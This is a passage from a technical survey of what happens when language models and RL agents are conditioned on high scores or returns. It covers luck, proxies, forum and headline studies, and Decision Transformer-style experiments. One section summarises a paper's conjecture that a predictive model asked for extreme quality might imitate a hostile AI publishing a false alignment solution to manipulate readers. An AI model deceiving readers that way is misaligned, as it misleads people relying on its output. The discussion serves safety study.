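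The two factors in Proposition 7.1 explain the failure. At a cutoff of 0.8, the proxy discriminates 2.9 times as sharply as the faithful label, and its correlation with the true advantage is 0.90. At 0.99, it discriminates 5.7 times as sharply, but the correlation is −0.18. Multiplying the two factors at 0.99 gives about −1, so the agent loses about as much as faithful conditioning would have gained.

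Russo suggests measuring how far the action probabilities have moved as an easy check on whether conditioning has worked. With a faithful label, the movement (measured by Russo as the χ² divergence) equals the relative gain. With a proxy, this equality fails. At the 0.99 cutoff, the probabilities move about 32 times as far as they do under the faithful label, and the average reward falls. The faithful label also limits how much any one action's probability can rise. In this example, it can at most double a lever's probability, whereas a cutoff of 0.99 could multiply it by 14.

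### Posts with an uncertain reception

Text generation looks like a safe case for this theory. When a language model adds a word, the text becomes one word longer, and no chance event affects the result. Russo notes that a model which imitates successful texts therefore reproduces their distribution exactly, if it learns perfectly. In a game of chance, an agent that copies the moves of lucky players may still get worse results, because it can't control the chance events that helped them.

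A post's vote count depends partly on luck even after the post is written, since the same post can do well one day and go unnoticed on another.

Suppose two kinds of post are equally common (the numbers are again invented). A careful explanation always gets between 200 and 400 votes, averaging 300. A wild claim usually gets 5 votes, but one time in 1,000 it spreads and gets 50,000, averaging about 55. If the user asks for at least 200 votes, the model returns the explanation about 1,000 times as often as the wild claim. If the user asks for at least 1,000, the model returns only wild claims, and 999 out of 1,000 of them would get 5 votes if posted.

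In this case, requesting an extreme score is a poor choice even for a user who cares only about votes. The score tag records how a text did in one showing, while the user needs a text that does well on average. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) describes the same problem for agents in uncertain environments, where a high target favours actions with a high upper tail over those with a high expected value. Experiments with such agents have confirmed the problem.

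The importance of this effect for text depends on how much scores vary when the same text appears again. If a post always got the same number of votes, conditioning on votes could not favour posts whose reception is uncertain. Averaging each post's score over many showings would have a similar effect, because the wild claim would then be tagged about 55 and the explanation about 300.

Averaging would not necessarily solve the problem on the forum with sensational posts, though. If some sensational posts reliably get huge scores and others reliably get low ones, their averages are as widely spread as their single scores, and sensational posts still top the ranking. The developer would need a score that measures quality better.

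### Quality and sensationalism among the winners

Selecting on a sum has another effect, which is easy to confuse with the ones above. Suppose now that every post has some degree of sensationalism, and that its score is its quality plus its sensationalism. The two are independent, and each is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. In the forum as a whole, a reader can't predict how good a post is from how sensational it is.

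Among high-scoring posts, a reader can infer a lot about a post's quality from its sensationalism. A post that scored 4 with a sensationalism of 3 must have a quality of 1, and one with a sensationalism of 1 must have a quality of 3. The correlation between the two traits is −0.71 in the top 10% by score, −0.82 in the top 1% and −0.87 in the top 0.1%. Statisticians call this Berkson's effect, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in 1946 in data on hospital patients.

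Even with Berkson's effect, average quality keeps rising with the requested score, because this is the equal-variance model again with sensationalism in place of noise. But the effect misleads people who look only at hits. They would find that the more sensational hits are worse written, and might conclude that sensationalism and good writing are at odds, though the two are unrelated across the whole forum. Anyone who studies popular content therefore needs to compare it with unpopular content too.

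The effect also applies to a model that writes one word at a time. Suppose the model is asked for a score of 4 and happens to begin with a lurid sentence. That sentence already accounts for much of the score, so a model that has learned the distribution correctly will continue with weaker material than it would after a plain opening. In this simple model, a user could get higher quality at the same target score by also supplying a sober first sentence. It would take an experiment to find out whether real language models respond this way.

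### Scores that never occur in training

All the mechanisms described so far operate even when the model has learned its data perfectly. A target value outside the training data causes a different problem, because the network has to extrapolate.

Suppose the invented forum with 1% sensational posts contains a million posts. About 240 score above 6, and about 230 of those are sensational. The highest score is probably around 11. If a user asks for a post with a score of 20, the formula for the odds implies that the post is almost certainly sensational and has a quality of −1. But the network was never given the formula and was trained only on posts with much lower scores.

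Two networks can make identical predictions for every score up to 11 and different ones at 20. As Rawat points out in discussing agents, the training objective does not constrain the response to a target so far above the data. The network might treat 20 like the highest score in its training data. It might exaggerate whichever features became more common as scores rose, or fail to interpret the number and write an average post.

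The result could even be better than the formula predicts. A network that had learned mainly from posts with scores between 0 and 3, where quality rises with the score, might extrapolate that trend and write an excellent post when asked for a score of 20, but this would need testing before anyone relied on it.

More data would help when the target score is higher than any in training, since a larger forum has posts with higher scores. In the mixed forum, more data would only teach the model more accurately that top-scoring posts are sensational. A developer can tell the two problems apart by lowering the target to a score that many training examples have. If quality is still poor, extrapolation cannot be the main cause.

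The boundary is not sharp, because a few examples only loosely determine how the model responds. In the invented forum, the model would have only about ten ordinary posts scoring above 6 to learn from, so it could easily overestimate or underestimate their share.

### Text too good for its usual authors

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) makes a related argument about a future language model that predicts text by working out what in the world could have produced it. In its example, the most likely explanation for an exceptionally strong game of chess was very strong human players in 1990, but a computer by 2022. A request for extreme quality therefore changes which author the model predicts, and so changes the text it produces.

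Hubinger and colleagues worry mainly about requests for something beyond what people are likely to produce, such as a complete solution to the problem of making advanced AI systems safe. If people are very unlikely to write it, less likely sources start to dominate, including a hostile AI system that publishes a false solution to manipulate its readers. This can happen even if the training data contains no text by such a system, as long as the model assigns some probability to its existence. They argue that this probability limits which requests are safe, because once the requested text is less likely to come from people than such a system is to exist, the system becomes the better explanation. The argument assumes that the system could produce whatever evidence the user asks for.

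Implausible text can also have more mundane explanations. The paper notes that the title "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would suit an April Fools' post as well as a serious request. On a forum whose best post ever had 5,000 votes, a count of 50,000 might suggest a celebrity author or many fake accounts, neither of which implies good writing.

All of this is conjecture. The paper's closest thing to evidence is a few single samples from versions of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. One version, given a title that promised a full solution to the alignment problem, wrote that no single solution exists. When the same title was presented as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote an introduction announcing a full solution. Changing the supposed author did change the text, but only in what it claimed to contain. OpenAI had also fine-tuned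 these models to follow instructions, which makes it harder to say what they were predicting.

The paper raises an objection to its own argument. A model asked for astonishingly good research might suppose that it is describing a world where the whole field is further ahead, and predict what ordinary researchers there would write. That would limit how strange its explanations need to become. The paper leaves open whether a real model would do this, since it depends on how the model generalises from its training data.

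## What the most popular human content is like

A model that has learned a forum well will respond to a request for the top score by imitating whatever the forum's members have put at the top. The last two sections used imaginary forums, which could only show what might be there. Studies of real sites give some idea of how much luck a post needs to reach the top, what sort of writing wins votes, and whether the winning posts are good. But most of these studies describe the average post or the top quarter, and few cover the top thousandth that an extreme request would target.

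### The same songs in eight worlds

The cleanest evidence about luck comes from the Music Lab experiment. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website where 14,341 people, mostly users of a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors rated each song they played and could then download it. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly assigned the rest to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. The counts in each world started from zero. Every world had the same songs and drew on the same audience, so if a song did well in one and badly in another, the difference was due to chance and its consequences.

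The experiment also measures each song's quality by its share of downloads among visitors who saw no download counts. This share reflects the tastes of that audience as well as the song.

Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among the independent visitors, with the hits getting a larger share and the flops a smaller one. It was also harder to predict which songs would succeed. Both effects grew in a second experiment, in which the site listed the songs by popularity instead of arranging them randomly in a grid. Quality still mattered, in that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

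A model trained on one world's download counts and asked for the most downloaded kind of song would therefore return songs that were better than average but also lucky, as in the regressional model. The best songs had the least predictable share of downloads. A strong song might win a modest or an enormous share, but a weak song almost never won an enormous one, so the highest counts probably belonged to good songs that were also lucky. With only 48 songs, however, the top 2% is a single song, so the experiment can't show what the top one in a thousand would be like. Salganik and colleagues also expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where advertising and reviews add to it.

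In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts later inverted the displayed popularity of the songs, so that the least popular appeared to be the most popular, and let 12,207 participants listen and download. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs regained their popularity in the long run.

Stoddard (2015) reports in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* that a later analysis of the Music Lab data found the download counts influenced which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it.

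### What one random vote does

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested herding by randomly changing the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. The paper's abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Social Influence Bias*, reports that a false upvote made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised the final rating by 25% on average, while users tended to correct false downvotes. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, describes the result as path dependence, since a comment's existing ratings affect the ones it gets next.

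The researchers randomly chose which comments received a false upvote, so those comments were as good on average as the others. The extra 25% is therefore pure error, the X in the formula U = V + X. Random selection makes this conclusion possible even though the experiment did not measure quality. The 25% is an average effect, so it doesn't show how much a stray vote matters at the top of the ranking.

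Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit that did include the most popular posts. From September 2013 to January 2014, their program picked the newest post every two minutes and upvoted it, downvoted it or left it alone. Four days later, the program recorded the post's score, and the researchers subtracted their own vote. Most of the 93,019 posts ended with a score of 2 or less.

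One upvote raised the final score by 11% on average, and one downvote lowered it by 5%. Posts with the extra upvote were 7.9% more likely than untouched posts to reach a score of 1,000, and 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000. A downvote did not change a post's chances of reaching the very top. The 7.9% and 24.6% figures are less certain than the averages because so few posts score this high.

The results were different for comments. An upvote did not clearly help them, which conflicts with the earlier experiment, but a downvote reduced a comment's chance of reaching a high score by 46.6%. Glenski and Weninger suggest that in a busy thread a single downvote may push a comment out of the 200 that Reddit shows by default.

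These figures suggest that a single upvote has little effect on which posts reach the top. About a third of the posts received a free upvote. If those posts were 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000 and the other two groups did equally well, they would make up 38% of the posts at that level instead of 33%. The free upvote also doesn't change a post's text, so a model trained on these posts would learn a slightly weaker link between good writing and high scores, but the upvotes wouldn't push it toward a worse kind of post.

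A post's early position matters much more. Stoddard selected articles on Hacker News, a link-sharing site for programmers, that entered the main ranking within half an hour of submission with exactly three upvotes. Their starting page depended largely on what else people had submitted around that time. Articles that started on the first page had a median final score of 35, compared with 5 for the second page and 4 for the third. Few visitors look beyond the first page, so timing led to very different scores for articles with the same early record.

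Stoddard discusses a study by Gilbert which found that more than half of the popular images on Reddit were reposts. The same picture might receive no upvotes the first time and thousands when reposted. Luck explains only part of this difference, because a repost can have a new title, and Stoddard cites research in which the wording of the title had a large effect on popularity. Still, a training set that contains both submissions has nearly the same content under a tag of 0 and a tag of several thousand, so a model can learn little from the pair about what makes a post popular.

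In these cases luck seems to multiply a post's score rather than add to it, since more people see a post in a prominent position and a larger share of viewers vote for a better post. When luck works this way, very uneven vote counts need not mean that the error is heavy-tailed, though none of these experiments measured the tail of the error directly.

### Which writing wins votes

*The Language of Approval* (Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan, 2026) is the largest study of the text itself. It used 11 million posts from 100 subreddits (Reddit communities) between May and September 2020, when readers could upvote a post for free or pay to give it an award or "gold". The researchers classed a post as high-scoring if it was in the top quarter of its subreddit for the month, and compared it with posts from the bottom half on the same day.

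The researchers wanted to know how a post's wording affects its votes, apart from the author's reputation and the time of posting. They compared posts in the same subreddit by authors with similar histories, and adjusted for the day and hour. The results are causal only if nothing else affects both the wording and the votes, which the researchers acknowledge they cannot test.

The table gives odds ratios for a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature. A ratio above 1 means the feature raises the odds of the reward, and a dash means the study found no statistically reliable effect.

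| Feature of the post | High score | Award | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invites broad discussion rather than asking for specific help | 1.43 | 1.15 | – |
| Easy to read | 1.40 | – | – |
| Share of sentences that are questions | 0.71 | 0.81 | – |
| Conjunctions | 0.92 | 0.97 | – |
| Toxicity | 0.95 | – | – |
| Hedging words such as "maybe" | 0.97 | 0.98 | – |
| Adverbs | 1.05 | 0.98 | – |
| Words about sadness | 1.01 | – | 1.06 |
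| Words about money | – | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| Words about power | – | – | 0.94 |

Posts that invite discussion tend to do better on both upvotes and awards, and questions tend to do worse on both. Adverb use is the only feature in the table with opposite effects on the two, and both effects are small. The results for gold have little in common with those for upvotes or awards. Gold's rarity may partly explain this, since the gold analysis had 54,000 posts, compared with 813,000 for scores, and would have missed many modest effects. Goyal and colleagues also suggest that people who pay to reward a post have more specific interests than people who vote for free.

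Much of this is good for anyone who requests highly rated posts, since clear writing does well and hostile writing does slightly worse. But posts that hedge also do a little worse than posts that sound certain, whether or not the certainty is justified. A narrow request for help does much worse than a general discussion topic, even though it may be exactly what its author needs to write.

Most of the effects are small. If the features are roughly normally distributed, an odds ratio of 1.43 means that high-scoring posts average about 0.36 standard deviations higher on that feature than low-scoring ones, other things being equal. For hedging, the difference is 0.03 standard deviations, too small for a reader to notice. A model that conditioned on a post being in the top quarter would make changes of about these sizes.

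Goyal and colleagues also tested how well the text predicts a high score. A classifier trained on all 100 subreddits rated a high-scoring post above a low-scoring one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Classifiers for single subreddits averaged 73%, and the best reached 92%. A large language model might predict scores better from the text, and some of the posts depended on images that the classifiers weren't given. But if the text predicts scores this weakly, much of what distinguishes high-scoring posts is not in the text, and asking a generator for a high score can change what it writes only moderately.

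A tagged model would also learn associations that the study was designed to remove, including wording that is just common among popular authors. For example, accounts less than 90 days old had about 6% lower odds of a high score even after the adjustments. A model asked for high scores would therefore write somewhat more like established members, even where their style doesn't earn votes.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers examined only highly upvoted comments, 16,000 of them, and listed the values they seemed to express, such as historical context, philosophy and dissent. When the researchers compared popular posts with unpopular ones in the new study, many of these values had no reliable effect or a slightly negative one. The earlier list therefore describes what popular comments contain but doesn't show what made them popular.

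All these results concern the top quarter of posts, which is a low threshold. Stoddard reported that a score of 23 put a post in the top tenth of the videos subreddit in 2012. The traits that distinguish a post with 500 votes from one with 20 may not be the ones that distinguish a post with 50,000. The study also did not compare votes with people's judgements of quality, and Goyal and colleagues warn that communities may reward entertaining posts over informative ones.

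### Different headlines for the same story

Headline tests can offer another way to separate popularity from quality. Between 2013 and 2015, the website Upworthy, famous for its clickbait, ran thousands of experiments that randomly showed readers different headlines for the same story. Any difference in clicks within a test therefore had nothing to do with the story's quality.

*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these tests, with 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks. In a headline of average length, each negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative, so one more negative word would raise the average click rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* extends the finding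 to shares.

Negative words affect headlines' click rates, but the effect is small compared with that of other differences between headlines. One test in the study compared four headlines for a story about a girl and five cartoons. Each contained one negative word, yet their click rates ranged from 0.66% to 1.10%.

Chance matters too. An average headline in the data received about 52 clicks, and a count of that size typically varies by about 14% through luck alone, six times the effect of a negative word. Someone who picked the headlines with the highest click rates would therefore get many that had simply been lucky, along with a slight excess of gloomy ones. (The study estimates an average trend over all headlines. Only 1% of them had click rates above 6%, and the highest reached 14.89%, but the analysis does not treat this group separately.)

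Clickbait also works by withholding information. Upworthy's founders had an early success when they renamed a video from "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" to "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and ...", and it attracted 17 million views. *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025), which recounts this story, used 8,977 Upworthy tests to find out whether vagueness generally wins clicks. Of nine earlier experiments, two had found that curiosity headlines helped, three that they hurt, and four had found no clear effect.

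Aubin Le Quéré and Matias scored each headline by how concrete its words were, on a scale from 0 to 5 where "tomato" scores 5 and "idea" scores 1.62. The more concrete headlines got more clicks when the headlines in a test were generally vague, but the vaguer ones did better when the headlines were generally concrete. The most successful headlines therefore revealed only part of the story.

Because clicks peak at moderate vagueness, a model that had learned the data well should respond to a request for the highest click rate with moderately vague headlines. These may still annoy readers, but they are less strange than the nearly empty headlines the request would favour if clicks rose steadily with vagueness. This study too estimates a general trend, so it could not have detected a small set of extremely successful headlines that broke the pattern. It also measures what people click on rather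 than what they are glad to have read.

The style that attracts clicks also changes over time. Robertson and colleagues found that Upworthy's later stories had much lower click rates than its early ones, and inferred that the site's style worked best while it was new. Facebook also changed its algorithm to show people less clickbait. A model trained on the whole archive without dates would associate the highest click rates with the early headlines, whose style had lost much of its appeal by the end of the archive.

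### How well popularity tracks quality

Stoddard found that votes and quality were more closely related on Hacker News and five subreddits than he had expected, even though herding could make votes a poor measure of quality. He defined an article's quality as the score it would receive if every article were shown to the same number of randomly chosen users, with no sign of what others thought of it. No site works this way, so he estimated that score from ordinary votes.

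For about two weeks in 2014 he recorded the position and votes of each article every ten minutes. He then fitted the model

$$v_i^t \sim \text{Poisson}\Bigl(\exp\bigl(p_i^t + q_i + \beta_{\text{age}}\,\text{age}_i^t + \beta_{\text{score}}\log S_i^t\bigr)\Bigr)$$

where v is the number of votes that article i receives in the ten minutes after time t. The term p is the effect of its position on the page, and the next terms after q allow for the article's age and for the influence of its current score S. What remains is q, the article's own power to attract votes. An article that collects ten votes near the bottom of the page has a higher q than one that collects ten at the top, because fewer people saw it. (For two of the subreddits, Stoddard left out the score term because it gave implausible results.)

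Stoddard checked the method on data from the Music Lab experiment, which included visitors who saw no download counts. A similar model, fitted to the eight worlds with counts, predicted how often these independent visitors had downloaded each song. The predictions were too low overall but got the songs' relative popularity right.

On the real sites, the rank correlation between estimated quality and final score was 0.80 for Hacker News, 0.54 to 0.75 for the subreddits, and 0.57 for Music Lab. Articles of similar quality could still end up with very different scores, but few excellent articles ended with low scores, and few mediocre ones became one of the most popular in their subreddit. The latter finding matters most for a request for top scores, because it directly concerns the top of the ranking. However, the samples were too small to say much about extremes. About 1,500 articles reached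 the main ranking on Hacker News, so its top 1% was about 15 articles.

Stoddard says the study's main limitation is that it leaves out articles nobody noticed. People submitted about 5,000 articles to Hacker News during those two weeks, and most never reached the main ranking. Some of those were probably good. This does little harm to someone who asks a model for top-scored articles, because overlooking good work makes a low score a poor sign of low quality but doesn't make a high score less reliable.

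A more serious problem is that the same votes determine both the score and the estimate of quality. If an article gets extra votes because a celebrity recommends it, the model counts them as quality because it has no term for that effect. In Music Lab, this kind of luck could average out over eight worlds, but an article on Reddit has only one history. The correlations for the real sites are therefore probably somewhat too high. Stoddard also discarded the observations from the top five positions in each subreddit, where the most popular articles appear for part of the time.

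He illustrates the result with "Gangnam Style", the most watched music video on YouTube in 2012. He would expect it to beat most other highly watched videos if a large number of people rated every video from that year, but he thinks a little-known video might well come first. Similarly, in the normal model, the posts with the highest scores are very good but seldom the best.

Stoddard's definition of quality suits a user who wants posts a forum's members would like. It is less suited to a user who wants accurate posts, because an appealing false story would get many votes even if every article had the same number of readers. His correlations measure how far luck and visibility distort the members' preferences, but a model conditioned on high scores would still inherit any mistakes the members share.

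## Agents asked for very high returns

Researchers have raised the score tag and measured the results with agents that play games or control simulated robots, because a simulator can score every attempt exactly. None of the studies of human content ran this test.

Most of these agents follow Decision Transformer, in which Chen and colleagues label each step of a recorded episode with its return-to-go, the total reward still to come. An episode with rewards of 2, 0 and 5 has returns-to-go of 7, 5 and 5. The network learns to imitate the recorded actions given these labels. To use the network, somebody sets a target return and, after each action, reduces it by the reward the agent received, until the episode ends. An agent that starts with a target of 7 and earns 2 continues with a target of 5.

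Subtracting earned rewards from the target makes an excessive request less realistic as the episode goes on. Suppose the best recorded return is 7 and the user asks for 20. Even if the agent matches the best recorded episode, its target is still 13 near the end, when no recorded episode had more than a few points left to earn.

### Requested and achieved returns

In 2021, Chen and colleagues varied the target return over a wide range on Atari games and simulated robot tasks. The achieved return correlated strongly with the target on every task, and nearly matched it in Pong and two of the robot tasks. They also report some success in the game Seaquest with targets above the best return in the data.

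Agents asked for high returns had their clearest success with a rare target on a small puzzle. The agent had to pick up a key in one room, cross a second room and open a door in a third. The training data came from an agent that moved at random and succeeded about 3% of the time. When asked for success, Decision Transformer solved the puzzle in 72% of attempts after training on 1,000 random episodes and in 95% after training on 10,000. The smaller dataset would have held about 30 successes and the larger one about 300.

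Agents gave weaker results when asked for returns far above those in the data. For their main Atari scores, Chen and colleagues set the target at about the best recorded return in Breakout and Pong, and at about five times the best in Qbert and Seaquest. They compared the agent with the same network trained without returns.

| Game | Target relative to best recorded return | Score with target | Score of plain imitation |
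|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | About 1× | 77 | 41 |
| Pong | About 1× | 17 | 10 |
| Seaquest | About 5× | 1,129 | 969 |
| Qbert | About 5× | 2,216 | 2,464 |

The differences in Seaquest and Qbert are within the spread between training runs, so the huge targets neither clearly helped nor hurt. These scores also don't show how far the agent went beyond its data, because the targets and the scores probably use different scales. Seaquest's target of 1,450 implies a best recorded return of about 290, yet plain imitation scored 969. The results are also five years old and come from small networks, including a three-layer network that controlled the robots.

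Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found clearer failures in a newer sweep, reported in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* They tested RvS, a return-conditioned method with a simpler network that Emmons and others introduced in 2021. They set the target at 70%, 90% or 110% of the way from a random agent's return to an expert's. A random agent scores 0 and an expert scores 100, so an agent that hit its target exactly would score roughly 70, 90 or 110.

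| Robot | Training data | Asked for 70 | Asked for 90 | Asked for 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Medium | 43 | 37 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah | Medium-replay | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| HalfCheetah | Medium-expert | 85 | 91 | 91 |
| Hopper | Medium | 52 | 48 | 38 |
| Hopper | Medium-replay | 53 | 53 | 34 |
| Hopper | Medium-expert | 65 | 96 | 107 |
| Walker | Medium | 71 | 72 | 69 |
| Walker | Medium-replay | 41 | 47 | 27 |
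| Walker | Medium-expert | 65 | 69 | 106 |

The medium data come from a partly trained agent, and the replay data record what such an agent did while it was learning. The medium-expert data combine episodes from a partly trained agent and an expert.

Raising the target return from 90 to 110 lowered the average score on all six datasets without expert episodes, but on none of the three that included them. Some of these drops are small compared with the variation across five training runs, but the HalfCheetah drops are hard to attribute to chance. With replay data and the highest target, the HalfCheetah robot did little better than one that moved at random. Chen and colleagues had already encountered this problem, and they set the HalfCheetah target at half the expert's return because its datasets contained lower returns.

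In the last row, a request for 90 produced only 69, but a request for 110 produced 106. Plain imitation of Walker's medium data scored 77 in Chen and colleagues' tests, and an expert scores about 100, so the combined dataset may have few episodes near 90. If so, 110 was the safer request because more of the data resembled it.

### When a request is safe

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out conditions under which an agent delivers the return that the user requests. Suppose every episode starts in the same situation and has H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Let f be the requested return and J the average return the agent gets. If the network has learned its data perfectly and the target falls by each reward received, then

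$$f - J \;\le\; \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

Here α is the coverage, the probability that a recorded episode has the requested return. The term ε measures luck as the largest chance that an action produces something other than its usual reward and next situation.

In ten-step episodes where actions misfire once in 1,000 times, the agent falls short by at most 1.2 points out of a possible 10 if a tenth of recorded episodes have the requested return. If only one in a hundred does, the bound is 10.2, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the 10 points available. A small amount of luck can do more harm when the target is rare, because lucky episodes make up a larger share of the few that reached it.

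When outcomes don't depend on luck, the agent achieves the return the user requests, however rare that return is in the data, as long as it occurs there. To get the best possible behaviour, the user must also know the best achievable return and ask for exactly that.

Because a real network learns from limited data, poor coverage causes trouble even when only the recorded agent's choices are random. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses between two rooms. In the better room, one action earns 1 point per step, but the recorded agent takes it only 10% of the time. In the worse room, the corresponding action earns 0.5 points per step, and the recorded agent takes it 50% of the time.

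Earning 3 points takes three good choices in the better room and six in the worse one. The probability of the six is 0.5⁶, about 16 times the 0.1³ probability of the three. Most episodes with 3 points therefore come from the worse room, and an agent asked for 3 points goes there. Higher targets strengthen this preference until they exceed the worse room's maximum, which is 10 points in a 20-step episode. To send the agent to the better room, the user would have to ask for more than 10 points, but fewer than one recorded episode in ten billion would score that high, so no realistic dataset could support the request.

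In a similar trap built in a simulator, the agent earned points in a goal area but lost them in a surrounding ring. The data came from a random walk, and a walk that reached the goal usually lost more points in the ring than it gained at the goal. Neither RvS nor Decision Transformer learned to earn a positive return. Both did much better when the reward rose gradually towards the goal, because ordinary episodes then carried information about where to go.

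### A gamble with a known price

Lucky outcomes in the data can mislead an agent asked for high returns, even when the data is unlimited. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows this with a task that has a single choice. A safe action always gives a reward of 1. A small gamble gives 1 half of the time and −6 otherwise, and a large gamble gives −5 on average and never exactly 1. The data comes from an agent that picks among the three at random.

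| Action | Share of all episodes | Chance of a return of 1 | Share of episodes that returned 1 | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1/3 | 100% | 2/3 | 1 |
| Small gamble | 1/3 | 50% | 1/3 | −2.5 |
| Large gamble | 1/3 | 0% | 0 | −5 |

An agent asked for a return of 1 copies the episodes that returned 1, so it takes the small gamble a third of the time. Its average return is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5) \approx -0.17$$

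although a certain 1 was available. Among the episodes it copies, the gamble always wins, because every losing gamble carries a different tag. The request was not even extreme, since half of all recorded episodes returned 1. In the experiment, Decision Transformer's best average over all targets was −0.02.

*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the high reward is rarer. One action has a 1% chance of a reward of 100, and another always gives a reward of 10. An agent asked for 100 takes the first action and receives 1 on average.

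Choosing a better target would fix that example, but not every case. Yang and colleagues and Brandfonbrener and colleagues both use an example with two levers, each of which gives a reward of 0 or 1. Suppose the good lever wins 90% of the time but the recorded agent pulls it only 10% of the time, while the bad lever has these numbers reversed. Wins from each lever then make up 9% of all episodes, so an agent asked for a win pulls each lever half of the time and wins 50% of the time. That beats the 18% in the data, consistent with Russo's guarantee for exact conditioning on success, but always pulling the good lever would win 90% of the time. Raising the target is not an option because 1 is already the highest possible return.

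Paster and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random. Decision Transformer won about 57% of its games. Increasing the data from 250,000 steps to 5 million made no difference, because the extra episodes contained the same proportion of luck.

### Tags without luck

Paster and colleagues' remedy, called ESPER, sorts the recorded episodes into groups and tags each episode with its group's average return instead of its own return. Training adjusts the sorting until knowing an episode's group no longer helps a network predict what the environment will do next. The group must still indicate which actions the agent took.

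In the gambling task, an ideal sorting puts each action in its own group. Winning and losing small gambles both have a tag of −2.5, and only the safe action has a tag of 1. When asked for a return of 1, the ESPER agent earned 1.0. It also won 81% of its games of 2048. In Connect Four, against an opponent that sometimes failed to block, it averaged 0.99 on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Paster and colleagues report Decision Transformer's best Connect Four average as 0.2 in their text and 0.8 in their table. ESPER needs a good model of the environment, and its results can vary with the training settings.

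Yang and colleagues object that two very different behaviours can have the same average return, and an agent asked for that return would blend them. Their method replaces the requested return with a learned code that summarises the rest of the episode. Training penalises the code for containing any information about a reward or next situation that the history and current action don't already provide, so the code can record that an agent gambled but not that it won.

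In this method, a program draws many possible codes, a second network estimates the average return for each, and the agent follows the code with the highest estimate. The user doesn't request a return. Yang and colleagues prove that these estimates are correct if both networks have learned perfectly. In the lever task, the agent came close to the best possible result. On a slippery-ice task, the method's advantage over Decision Transformer was greatest when the recorded agent had played badly.

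### A new target at every step

Removing luck does not let an agent combine the good parts of different episodes, a process researchers call stitching. One recorded robot may reach the halfway point quickly and then get lost, while another gets there late but finishes well. No recorded episode has both the fast start and the good finish, so the network has no example of the return they would earn together. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls stitching "the central limitation" of the approach.

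Liu and colleagues address this problem with a method called R2CSL, which replaces the running target with a new estimate at every step. A second network estimates the highest return that recorded episodes went on to earn from the current situation, and the agent uses that as its target. Once the robot is halfway, its target is the best return recorded from that point on, regardless of how it got there. Liu and colleagues prove that, with ideal estimates, this does at least as well as any valid target that falls by the reward received.

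In practice, the second network estimates a high percentile of the recorded returns, because the maximum is hard to estimate from a few examples. The right percentile depends on how common high returns are in the data. In a simple maze where 10% of recorded episodes reached the goal, the 95th percentile worked and the 85th failed. When only 1% reached it, the 90th percentile failed and the agent needed the 99th.

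Across the nine robot datasets, R2CSL with the 99th percentile totaled 602, compared with 491, 524 and 503 for RvS at its three fixed targets. Much of this gain probably comes from finding a suitable target rather than from stitching. If RvS could use the best of its three targets on each dataset, it would total 587, and without the HalfCheetah replay dataset it would lead R2CSL 572 to 563. This comparison slightly favors RvS because its targets are picked after seeing the scores. In medium-sized mazes from a standard benchmark, where stitching matters most, both methods scored below 1 out of 100.

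The proof also appears to need a deterministic environment, although the theorem doesn't state this condition. In the earlier choice between a certain 10 and a 1% chance of 100, if the recorded agent took each action half of the time, the prize of 100 appears in 0.5% of episodes. The 99th percentile of returns is then 10, so an agent that requests it takes the certain payment. The 99.9th percentile and the true maximum are both 100, so an agent that requests either one chooses the 1% chance.

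### What applies to posts and images

RvS did worst where its data had few episodes near the target return. Developers of any generator with score tags should therefore count the examples near a target score before offering that score to users.

Luck affects how many votes a forum post gets, so ε in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound would be the chance that a post gets a score other than its usual one. For exact vote counts that chance is close to 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Under ESPER's approach, the developer would tag each post with the average score of similar posts. The developer would have to group posts by their content rather than by how well they happened to do, and none of these experiments shows that this works for text.

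The agents' failures are less informative about bad proxies, because the return in these tasks is usually the goal itself. The HalfCheetah robot's failure was obvious from its score of 5. A language model could fail while scoring well, by writing clickbait that actually gets 50,000 upvotes.

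## Language models given score tags

A model can raise its score without writing anything better, so an experiment on text needs to measure both the score that the tag refers to and something independent, such as the opinion of human readers or whether a program works. Several studies from 2022 and 2023 measured both. Most found that asking for a high score helped, but most also asked for scores that were quite common in their data.

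### Good and bad sentences

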